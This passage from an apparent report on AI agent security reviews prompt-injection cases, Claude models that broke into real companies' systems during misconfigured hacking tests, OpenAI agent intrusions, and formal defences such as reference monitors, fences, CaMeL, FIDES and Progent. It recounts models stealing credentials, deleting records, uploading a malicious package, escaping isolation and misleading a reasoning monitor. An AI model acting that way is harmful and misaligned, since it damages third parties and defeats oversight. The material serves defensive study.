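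As with the gym, the agent had read no hostile text that a filter could have removed. Least privilege in its usual form would not have helped much either, because the agent had no login to the portal that anyone could restrict. Its only access was a connection to the open internet, and it was an internal agent without the safeguards that OpenAI normally puts on its public models.

OpenAI lacked a control on what the agent could do to other people's servers. The simplest such control would be a list of approved websites, but that suits a research agent badly because nobody knows in advance which pages will be useful. The government's site also had a flaw that anyone on the internet could have used. Marles compared it to a fence that was not very high.

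Neither side noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of agent runs. It notified the government on 10 September, nearly three months after the breach, by email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days later.

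### Claude models in misconfigured tests

The most serious documented intrusions happened during safety testing. Anthropic regularly gives its models capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve hidden information. A misconfiguration in test environments built by an outside partner, Irregular, left the models connected to the internet, although they had been told in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access.

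Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three cases in July, and in September Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. In four runs it extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It also deleted records.
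- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious Python package to PyPI. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials leaked from it to get into more of that company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
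- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

Isolation from the internet failed, and Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened with it in place. The only remaining safeguard was a sentence in the prompt, which had no effect on the network. That sentence may have done harm by giving the models a reason to treat real computers as part of the exercise. The Opus 4.6 case also points to a smaller omission, the lack of a way for the agent to give up.

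Anthropic has revised its view of how far the models were at fault. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, because the models had taken the information in the prompt as true. By September it had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes two faults: a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

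The research model's decision to stop is also less encouraging because the model continued the attack in most cases when Anthropic reran the incident from various points. Opus 4.7 responded better to information about permission, and attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Newer models do better but are still not safe. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because, before doing anything harmful, the models said that the environment was simulated, which this time was true.

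Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the three original incidents. Its new live monitors caught such behaviour reliably. The classifiers in auto mode, the safeguard behind the zero result in Anthropic's browser test, would have blocked two of the three. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A check that interprets text, unlike a firewall that blocks all outgoing connections, can therefore be misled by the agent's own text as well as by an attacker's.

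Isolation can also fail. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and had reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The boundary around such an environment is itself software, and a capable model may find a flaw in it. In a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access instead of isolating it, and it took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

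All of these Claude models were running without their usual cyber safeguards and had been told to break into something. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, which is a reasonable conclusion from these incidents. The gym and Medicare agents are better evidence about everyday work, because one was asked to book a class and the other to look up some statistics.

### Causes and controls

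| Case | Outcome | Main cause | Control that would have limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Demonstration, no known victim | Injected text | Keeping outside email apart from internal files |
| Claude for Chrome | Demonstration | Excess permission for other extensions | Checking that the user started the task |
| Alibaba Cloud | Real attempt, no known loss | Injected text | Sending data only to approved addresses |
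| Gym booking | Another customer lost a waiting-list place | Model overreach | Authorisation check on the gym's server, or user approval |
| Medicare portal | Real intrusion, no personal data known to be involved | Model overreach | Limits on the agent's connections, and a repaired website |
| Claude tests | Real intrusions, data taken and deleted | Model overreach, then stolen credentials | Isolation from the internet |

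In these six cases, the confirmed harm came from agents that overreached, and the cases of injected text have no known victim. This doesn't show that injection is less dangerous, because an AI company can search its own records for a model that broke out of a test but has no comparable way to detect a fraud against another organisation's accounts department.

None of the controls in the last column requires a model to recognise hostile text. The choice of controls partly reflects hindsight, because the right rule is easy to name once the damage is known, but a company has to choose its rules beforehand. One such rule is easy to find for the accounts assistant, which needs to contact only its mail server, its database and its bank. Blocking all other connections would cause the company almost no inconvenience.

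Stolen credentials appear in the table only as a second step. Once the Claude models were on the internet, they got into the companies' systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login. Agents and people could use the same kind of opening in the exposed servers that researchers have counted in public scans. Restricting an agent's own login gives no protection if the agent can find and use a more powerful one.

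### Why incidents cannot be turned into a rate

Most incident reports lack the denominator needed to calculate a rate. The Claude tests are a partial exception. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, were part of an incident. That rate is for models told to attack something and can't be applied to agents that pay invoices. The count was also incomplete because the search had missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth incident in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts then found no other cases as serious.

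Cases also become known only if someone looks for them. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in the July report, and neither had noticed anything. Sharma called the gym case Australia's first known autonomous cyberattack when the story appeared on 10 August. The Medicare breach had happened seven weeks earlier, but the public did not learn of it until September. Ranking AI companies by published incidents would therefore mostly penalise the ones that search their records and report what they find.

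Failed attempts are even harder to count. When a model ignores an injection in an email, it answers the email as usual, and nobody has a reason to look at the email again unless a detector flags the text. A company with no recorded incidents may have faced no attacks, resisted hundreds, or missed one that worked.

Controlled tests can measure rates of ordinary rule-breaking, but only in simulated settings. In the three benchmarks that Hong and colleagues used, agents given the rules only in their prompt broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. On the benchmark that includes airline bookings, replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 lowered the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%. Many of those violations would be minor in practice, and the rates can't be used to estimate the number of real incidents. But they make it likely that agents overstep their instructions far more often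 than the few published cases suggest.

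## What can be proved about filters and about checks outside the model

Tests and incident reports can show that a safeguard failed, but they can't show that it will stop an attack nobody has tried. A proof can, if the real system meets the proof's assumptions. Researchers have proved that some attacks defeat every fast filter, and that certain checks outside the model prevent certain leaks. Both results depend on assumptions that many real products don't meet.

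### How well models separate instructions from data

Instructions and data reach the model as one sequence of tokens, so it isn't obvious what it would mean for a model to keep them apart. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, propose a definition. They treat a model $g$ as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. They take a task $s$, some data $d$ and a probe $x$, which is a short extra request, and compare the model's outputs when the probe is in the data with its outputs when the probe is among the instructions:

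$$\mathrm{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)}\left[\,D\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)\right]$$

$D$ measures how much two distributions of outputs differ, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many combinations of task, data and probe. The score is zero for a model that simply joins its two inputs, because it produces the same outputs in both cases, and high for a model that never treats data as instructions.

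Nobody can compute this score exactly because it involves every possible output. Zverev and colleagues estimate it with probes that have a one-word answer. In one test, the task is to classify the tone of a text about a product launch that also contains a question about what to call a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question instead of only classifying the text. Among the tests in which the model gives the word when the probe is an instruction, the estimated separation score is the share in which the word is absent when the probe is in the data. A second score, utility, is the share of all tests in which the model gives the word when the probe is an instruction.

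The researchers ran 9,160 such tests on nine models from 2024 or earlier. They also tried to improve the scores by searching for the best prompt wording and by training the models further. Each cell below gives separation, then utility.

| Model | No mitigation | Best prompt | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8%, 83.3% | 95.3%, 96.6% | Not tested |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2%, 36.7% | 92.4%, 15.3% | 95.0%, 30.1% |
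| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3%, 83.3% | 62.6%, 59.7% | 93.3%, 16.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3%, 84.8% | 30.8%, 86.2% | 97.0%, 69.2% |
| Average of seven open models | 37.5%, 67.8% | 52.6%, 62.3% | 95.5%, 50.0% |

Further training brought separation close to the maximum, but the models became worse at following real instructions. Only GPT-4 with a good prompt did well on both, but it had also generated much of the test material, and it still answered hundreds of probes that it should have treated as data. More capable models did not separate better, and within a family they often did worse, perhaps because they can do two tasks at once where a weaker model manages only one.

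Separation scores can't be converted into attack success rates. The probes are harmless questions that nobody adapted to get past a defence, so a model that scores 95% could still fail against a determined attacker. But the tests put the data in the user's message, and developers train models to answer users, so the scores without mitigation probably make the models look worse than they are. The tests also involve only a single exchange without tools. Zverev and colleagues point out that experiments can't prove that separation is impossible, and they suspect that the solution lies in the architecture of the models. *ASIDE* (2025) takes this approach by rotating the embeddings of data (the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model), so that the same word is represented differently in a document than in an instruction. This makes it easier for the model to tell data from instructions,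 but the model can still confuse them.

### Prompts that no fast filter can catch

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a narrower impossibility. The setting is a powerful, untrusted model behind a filter. The filter's builders can test prompts on the model but can't look inside it, and the filter has to let ordinary prompts through. The theorem states that for any sufficiently varied source of ordinary prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the ordinary ones.

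The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool from the 1990s. They are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve. The version in the proof asks for

$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two large primes. Whoever chose the primes can use them to shorten the calculation. Everyone else, as far as anyone knows, has to square a number $t$ times in a row, and extra processors don't help. If such a puzzle conceals a harmful request, a model with enough time can solve it and read the request. A filter with much less time can't even detect that there is a request.

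Cryptographers generally accept that time-lock puzzles exist, though nobody has proved it. The speed gap is also realistic, since most detectors are small models. A company could pay for a filter as capable as the model, but Ball and colleagues note that it would then need to ensure the filter itself was trustworthy. The least realistic part is the model, which the proof constructs to find and solve hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues admit that this may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before, citing a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum in which a flaw that had looked like a theoretical edge case cost more than $60 million. This is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but it isn't evidence that any model in use behaves this way. The theorem rules out a filter that works for every possible model, but testing is still needed to find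 out how many attacks a particular filter misses when used with a particular model.

A second theorem covers filters on the model's output and holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It applies where harm is hard to recognise, for example in a complex business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. Where harm is easy to recognise, Ball and colleagues say, an output filter is trivial to build. An agent's tool calls are also outputs, and some are easy to check. For example, a program can look up whether a payment is going to an account the company has on file, and the theorem doesn't rule out such a program. Ball and colleagues' general conclusion, that filters outside the model cannot achieve safety, is therefore too broad for an agent whose dangerous actions are few and easy to check, though it is more convincing for an agent that writes code or gives advice.

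### The reference monitor

The idea of a small program that checks every action is much older than language models. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Guards and locked doors would not protect such a system from a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could run any program. The study proposed a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

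- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it, with no way around.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

The study found that a Honeywell operating system of the time failed this standard. The hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory, but this check was suspended while the operating system worked on the user's behalf. The operating system also had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

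An agent's model resembles the malicious user because it has a legitimate place in the system and may attempt any action. For the accounts assistant, a short program that compares each payment with the accounts on file could meet all three requirements. The program would no longer meet the second if the assistant also had a browser logged in to the bank. A language model that judges tool calls, like the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode, can't meet the third because nobody can test every text it might receive.

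Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They offered the principles as a substitute for a complete method of building large systems without security flaws, which they said did not exist, in a passage reproduced on the web page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*. One of the eight is least privilege, and another is complete mediation, which requires every access to be checked. Several of the others also apply directly to agents. Fail-safe defaults means refusing whatever nobody has explicitly permitted. The MCP servers that carry out a destructive action when their confirmation step is unavailable do the opposite. Open design means that security must not depend on keeping the mechanism secret, as it partly does in MELON, the detector that runs an agent twice.

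Checking access doesn't control where information goes afterwards. The accounts assistant may read the invoice database and may send email, so a monitor that checks only these two permissions would let it email one supplier's bank details to another. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls the missing protection "confinement", which means letting a borrowed program use data while making sure that it can't release the data.

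### Why noninterference is too strict

In 1982 the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave a strict definition of what it means for no information to escape. Noninterference requires that an observer's view does not depend on the secrets at all. If the observer does the same things in two runs, and only the secrets differ between them, the observer must see the same results:

$$\mathrm{Act}(r_1) = \mathrm{Act}(r_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Obs}(r_1) = \mathrm{Obs}(r_2)$$

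Here $\mathrm{Act}$ is what the observer does in a run, such as sending an email, and $\mathrm{Obs}$ is what the observer gets back.

A useful assistant can rarely meet this standard. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of a calendar assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with its user's free times, whoever sends them. Every reply depends on the private calendar, so every reply violates noninterference. The accounts assistant would violate it by telling a supplier when an invoice is due.

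The traditional remedy is declassification, a written policy that lists which secrets the system may release. Someone has to write the policy for each task, and it doesn't distinguish what the task discloses from what an injection adds. A model can obey a stranger's instruction without revealing anything extra, so obedience alone is a simpler but poor test of whether an agent is insecure. For example, if an attacker tells the calendar assistant to send the user's free times and it obeys, the attacker learns nothing that an ordinary meeting request wouldn't have revealed.

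### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Dongol's solution is to compare the agent with a reference agent whose model never obeys untrusted content. Both agents follow the same plan, which a trusted planner fixes from the user's request before either agent reads any untrusted content. In both, the model does the steps that need language, such as writing a summary, and the same monitor allows or denies every tool call and every read of untrusted content.

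Leaving aside some technical detail, let $L(A)$ be the set of all pairs of secrets that an attacker can tell apart by sending some input to agent $A$ and watching what comes back. The real agent is relatively secure if

$$L(\text{agent}) \subseteq L(\text{reference})$$

so that an injection never lets the attacker distinguish two secrets that the plan would have kept indistinguishable. No release policy is necessary, because the plan's own behaviour takes its place. The calendar assistant passes, since a genuine meeting request makes the reference agent send the same free times. If the assistant also holds a password-reset code and an injection makes it send that, it fails, because no email makes the reference agent send the code. Dongol adapted the idea from research on processors, which guess what a program will do next and can leak data when they guess wrong. There the reference is a processor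 that doesn't guess.

Dongol's Leaky Summariser example shows how the comparison works. Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The plan is to look up her account number, read the email and show her a summary, with no outgoing call. However, the agent also has a tool that fetches web pages. The email comes from an attacker and contains an instruction that makes the agent fetch a web address with the account number in it. If two runs use the same email but different account numbers, the attacker, who controls the website, receives a different request in each. The reference agent never fetches anything, so its attacker can't tell the two runs apart. Alice's agent is therefore not relatively secure, because it reveals a difference that the reference agent doesn't.

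The Fenced Summariser is the same agent with a "fence", a rule in the monitor that withdraws the fetch tool when the agent reads the email. The model may still follow the instructions in the email and request the fetch, but the monitor blocks the request, so the attacker sees nothing in either run. Alice still gets her summary because the plan doesn't require the tool.

### Where the fence has to go

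In a processor, a barrier just before the leaking instruction is enough to stop the leak. This doesn't work for an agent because an injection adds its own tool call, which the model may make at any point after reading the injected text. Dongol shows the difference with three agents that can send messages, each with a step in its plan that locks the sending tool for the rest of the run.

| Agent | Position of the lock | What an injection can do |
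|---|---|---|
| Late Fence | After reading the email and then a secret | Send the secret before the lock |
| Middle Fence | After reading the email, before reading the secret | Send private data already in memory |
| Early Fence | Before reading the email | Nothing, because sending is already locked |

The Middle Fence is a mistake because agents often hold data from earlier work, which an attacker can target instead of the file the designer wants to protect. Designers can easily miss this because the agent hasn't yet opened that file.

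Restricting an agent's tools also limits what it can do for the user. If the monitor withdrew the accounts assistant's email and payment tools when the first supplier's email arrived, no injection could make the assistant use them, but the assistant also couldn't answer the email or pay the invoice.

An approval step can make such tools usable after the agent has read untrusted text, but the protection depends on exactly what is approved. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, and the approval lets the agent send one message with any content. An injection can then use up the approval to send private data, and Alice's reply never goes out. If she approves the exact message instead, an injection can send only that text. Limits on the number of calls have a similar weakness. If the agent can send one message per run, an injection that acts before the planned message is sent can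 use up the limit with a different message. For the accounts assistant, an employee should therefore approve a specific sum to a specific account rather than approve a payment in general.

### The fence theorem

Dongol proves that a fence makes every plan relatively secure under the following conditions:

- The monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could call, at the first untrusted read at the latest, and never gives it back.
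- Each instruction that the model obeys results in a single tool call.
- The moments at which the model obeys follow a schedule fixed in advance. They can't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers, though the content of an injected call can include any secret in the agent's memory.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the calls that get through, but not their timing, and sees no sign of the calls that the monitor denies.
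- The run comes to an end.

Under these conditions, the attacker can choose which texts the model obeys, when it obeys them and what it puts in the calls. The proof works because the two agents differ only in the injected calls, and the monitor silently denies each of these without changing its own state. The reference agent can wait while this happens, and then both agents continue with the same step of the plan. The attacker therefore sees exactly the same messages from both.

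An agent that works through one email after another eventually needs its tools back. A further version of the theorem allows this if the agent first starts a fresh session, with nothing from earlier emails in the model's context, and if the model doesn't go on obeying injections forever. Returning the tools without clearing the context is unsafe, because an old email can still take effect. Long-term memory can cause the same problem. Dongol models an attack on ChatGPT, reported in 2024, in which a web page got the assistant to store an instruction that returned in later conversations. A fence stops this attack if it treats stored memories like any other untrusted text, but not if it trusts them.

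The theorem also assumes that the software around the model works as described. A trusted program must carry out the plan, and the model must be able to reach tools and outside text only through the monitor. An agent with an unmonitored browser fails this second condition, however good its monitor is.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem doesn't apply if the model chooses every tool call as it goes along, because there is then no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. Many ordinary agents work this way, including the accounts assistant and, generally, agents built on a simple loop. To use the theorem, the company would have to rebuild the assistant so that its steps were fixed before it opened any email. That is easy for "pay invoice 4417" but hard for "deal with today's supplier emails", where the steps depend on what the emails contain.

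The theorem is also limited to leaks. It excludes hijacking, in which an injection makes the agent do something harmful without revealing anything, such as paying the wrong account. A fence that withdrew the payment tool would prevent that payment, but relative security doesn't test for such harm, so an agent could pass the test and still make the payment.

Side channels, such as clues from the size of encrypted messages, are also excluded, as are malicious tools and tools whose answer depends on the query, such as search engines. Dongol lists tool poisoning as out of scope, but an appendix models a simplified form in which a malicious MCP server hides instructions in a tool's description. A fence that withdraws every tool an injection could misuse also works in this case if the agent treats the descriptions as its first untrusted read, but most agents would then have very few tools from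 the start.

Even where relative security applies, it can be too weak a test. A monitor that denies every call satisfies it automatically, since neither agent can then reveal anything. Dongol therefore advises checking separately whether the agent completes its tasks.

The definition can also miss a serious leak. Suppose the accounts assistant tells anyone who asks whether a given account number matches the one on file. An attacker can tell any two possible numbers apart by asking about one of them, so the reference agent already counts as leaking every pair. An injection that makes the assistant send the whole number adds no new pair, so the assistant passes, even though the attacker has obtained in one email what might otherwise have taken millions of guesses. Dongol gives a stricter version, "uniform" relative security, which rules this out by not letting the reference agent's input depend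 on the secret, and fences meet this version too.

### Proofs and samples of attacks

Anderson's study considered "tiger teams", groups of experts who test a system by trying to break into it. No team was known to have failed by 1972. A team that breaks in has found a flaw, but the study concluded that if a team fails, the system's security is still unknown. Prompt-injection benchmarks have the same limitation because they contain only attacks that somebody thought of.

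The fence theorem covers every email that an attacker could write and every model, including future ones, whose response stays within the stated conditions. A company could therefore replace its model with another that meets the conditions without a new proof. But the conditions exclude some behaviour that is routine for agents, such as adjusting the next call after one is refused. Dongol leaves models that behave this way to future work.

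A worst-case proof can also be too pessimistic about a real product. Dongol proves that spotlighting, the marking of untrusted text, can let injected instructions through no matter which marks the developer chooses, because a worst-case model could follow instructions in marked text as readily as in unmarked text. The marks therefore provide no guarantee, but only a test can measure how often a particular model ignores them.

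Dongol wrote the proofs with the help of Anthropic's Claude models, and Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified all of them. Nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning, much as nobody has to trust a model behind a good monitor. Isabelle can't check whether the definitions describe a real agent, so people had to compare them with the paper by hand. A company would similarly have to compare the theorem with its own software. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) found that the quality of this software matters a great deal, since a carelessly written monitor let through many attacks that a stricter one blocked.

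## Tests of designs that enforce limits outside the model

A proof about an agent with a fixed plan doesn't show how much useful work the agent can still do. Researchers have built several such agents, and others that decide some steps as they go. They have measured how many attacks get through and how many ordinary tasks the agents can no longer complete.

### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) collected six designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a harmful action. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable security guarantees, so each design limits the tasks an agent can do in return for protection.

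| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through tool results, since the model doesn't get them |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what a planned call contains, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
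| Two models | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Corrupt the values that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program for the task before any untrusted data comes in | Change values inside the program's fixed steps |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as the choice of a database query |

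Willison proposed the two-model pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and can only return an answer. An ordinary program stores each answer in a variable, which the privileged model can refer to without seeing its contents. For example, the accounts assistant's privileged model could request a lookup of "the invoice number in variable 1", and the program would fill in the number. A hostile instruction in the email would reach only the quarantined model, which has no tools to misuse, though it might return the wrong number.

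### The accounts assistant under CaMeL

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, extends the two-model pattern. The privileged model writes a program from the user's request alone. Every value in the program carries labels that record where it came from, and the software checks these labels against security rules before each tool call. Willison (2025) welcomed the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after two and a half years of what he called "alarmingly little progress" on the problem.

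Suppose an employee asks the accounts assistant to pay the invoice mentioned in a supplier's latest email and to send the supplier the payment date. A system like CaMeL would work roughly as follows:

1. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the email, extracts the invoice number, looks up the invoice, pays it and replies to the supplier. It hasn't seen the email yet.
2. The software fetches the email and labels it untrusted. The quarantined model extracts the invoice number, which inherits the label.
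3. The database returns an amount and an account. Both come from the company's own records, but an untrusted number determined which record the assistant looked up, so the result also depends on the email.
4. Before the payment, the software applies the company's rule. A rule that bans all untrusted influence would block the payment. A more practical one would allow it if the invoice is due and belongs to the supplier the employee named.
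5. The reply goes to the supplier's address on file, with text that the quarantined model wrote.

A hostile email can't add a second payment, choose a different account or forward the mailbox, because the program has no step for any of these. It can still name a different invoice from the same supplier, prevent payment by giving no usable number, or affect the reply's wording. If the company's rule only checked that the account belonged to some known supplier, the email could also get another supplier's invoice paid.

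A request to "deal with today's supplier emails" is harder because the privileged model has to write the program's branches for different kinds of email in advance. The 2026 paper *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* applies the design to agents that operate a screen, where planning in advance is laborious. Its plans for tasks in the Chrome browser averaged about 51 tool calls and 52 branches, presumably because the planner must anticipate what each page might show. If a branch depends on untrusted content, an attacker can also choose which of the planner's paths the program takes, but can't add a new one.

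Aljumaily and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. On these figures, CaMeL fails about one in twelve of the tasks that an undefended system can complete.

### FIDES and the spread of labels

Microsoft's FIDES lets the agent change its plan, at a price. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe two labels for each piece of data. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. This is taint tracking, because the labels stay with the data as the agent uses it. If the agent derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, then $z$ is untrusted if either source is, and its permitted readers are

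$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

The software then blocks a consequential call, such as a payment, if untrusted content has influenced it, and blocks a call that sends data out unless every recipient is permitted to read that data. A company can apply either or both rules to a tool, and can set different rules for each of the tool's arguments. For an email, it might require the recipient to be trusted but not the text.

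In an ordinary agent, labels spread too far to be practical. After the accounts assistant read one supplier's email, its whole context would count as untrusted, and it could make no payments for the rest of the session. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted results in variables, as in the two-model pattern. The planner can open a variable, but its context then becomes untrusted and the software blocks consequential calls. The planner can also send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email is an enquiry about an overdue invoice. The answer is still untrusted, but it carries only one bit, and a company may accept that much influence on the planner.

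Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o and a fixed attack. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none with the rules on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring had counted three successes with the rules on, but the researchers dismissed them after checking by hand. The cases they excluded across all agents included calls that the software had blocked, messages that the rules allowed, and attacks that only altered text. The result therefore shows that no attack broke the rules, though hostile text could still have had an effect.

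The cost was much higher than CaMeL's overall figure suggests. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed with no attack under way.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and rules, nothing hidden | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES lost almost half the tasks in banking, the setting closest to the accounts assistant. Many of these failures were intended, because the user asks the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the rules forbid when the file is untrusted. The right tool calls depend on such content in 43.8% of the banking tasks, compared with 5.0% of the office tasks. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o mixed up variables or opened them needlessly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel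 tasks instead of 41%. Better models should therefore recover some of the lost tasks, but not those that require following untrusted instructions.

### Approvals as part of the cost

Comparisons of this kind may be unfair to enforcement, because the undefended agent acts freely while many real products ask a person to approve each consequential action. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) therefore also counted approvals in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. They compared an agent that asks for approval every time with agents that use labels and ask only when a call fails a rule. One of these was Prudentia, their extension of FIDES, whose planner has access to the rules and can take them into account when planning. The results below are for AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini.

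| Agent | Approvals needed on completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels and rules, nothing hidden | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Labels can therefore save staff time as well as add protection at a company that already requires approval for every payment. However, the researchers assumed that people approve every harmless request and stop every attack, and real reviewers are far less reliable.

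Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole document. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But Prudentia then treats every sentence in the email as trusted, including any hostile one the user overlooked. This is reasonable for a colleague's to-do list but a poor option for mail from strangers.

Enforcement interferes little with an agent's work when the task doesn't depend on what the untrusted text says. On WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. The tasks were only to upvote a post or comment on it, so the planner never had to open the hostile text.

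### Progent's permission rules

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses rules about tools and their arguments instead of labels on data. If the task is "pay invoice 4417", the rules might allow the accounts assistant to look up and pay that invoice and nothing else. An ordinary program checks each tool call against the rules and blocks any that no rule allows.

Progent uses a language model to write the rules for each task, based on the user's request, and to propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether each change would allow any new tool calls. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically, but any that add permissions need approval. Hostile text may still lead the model to propose a new permission, but that permission won't take effect unless it is approved.

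Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. The agents remained about as useful on both. Only 6% of the rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval. These are hard to judge because a genuine to-do list and an injection both lead to requests for more permissions. A company can have Progent refuse all such requests, approve them all or pass them to a person. Approving them all would remove the protection against injections that expand the agent's permissions.

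The protection also depends on the first set of rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees hold only if the rules are correct and complete, and that people make mistakes when writing rules by hand. A model can also make mistakes. If its first set of rules allows payments to anyone, the solver will not reject that rule.

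### A monitor tested on models that obey the attacker

Most of these tests compare one design with an undefended agent, but Aljumaily and colleagues compared prompt-level defences and monitors on the same 13 tasks. The agents had 12 simulated tools, including ones for email, a database and the settings of industrial equipment. A separate program checked the effects of each tool call to determine whether the attacker had succeeded. The agents ran on two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 156 attacked runs for each combination of model and defence.

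The strictest monitor, called task-bound, allows only actions that the user's request authorises, and it keeps confidential data from leaving. Each cell below gives the share of attacked runs in which the model proposed the attacker's call, then the share in which the attacker achieved their goal.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67%, 66% | 86%, 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65%, 65% | 55%, 55% |
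| Warning and marked text | 47%, 42% | 42%, 40% |
| Marked text and detector | 12%, 10% | 0%, 0% |
| List of allowed tools | 63%, 42% | 88%, 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 67%, 10% | 81%, 21% |
| Strict argument checks | 67%, 9% | 81%, 22% |
| Task-bound monitor | 64%, 1.3% | 84%, 7.7% |
| Task-bound monitor, marked text and detector | 12%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

The attacks were highly effective against both models behind the task-bound monitor, but the monitor admitted only 2 of 156 attacks with the smaller model and 12 of 156 with the larger one. All 14 were in a single task, where the agent was allowed to write a status report and the attacker wanted the report to contain a false statement.

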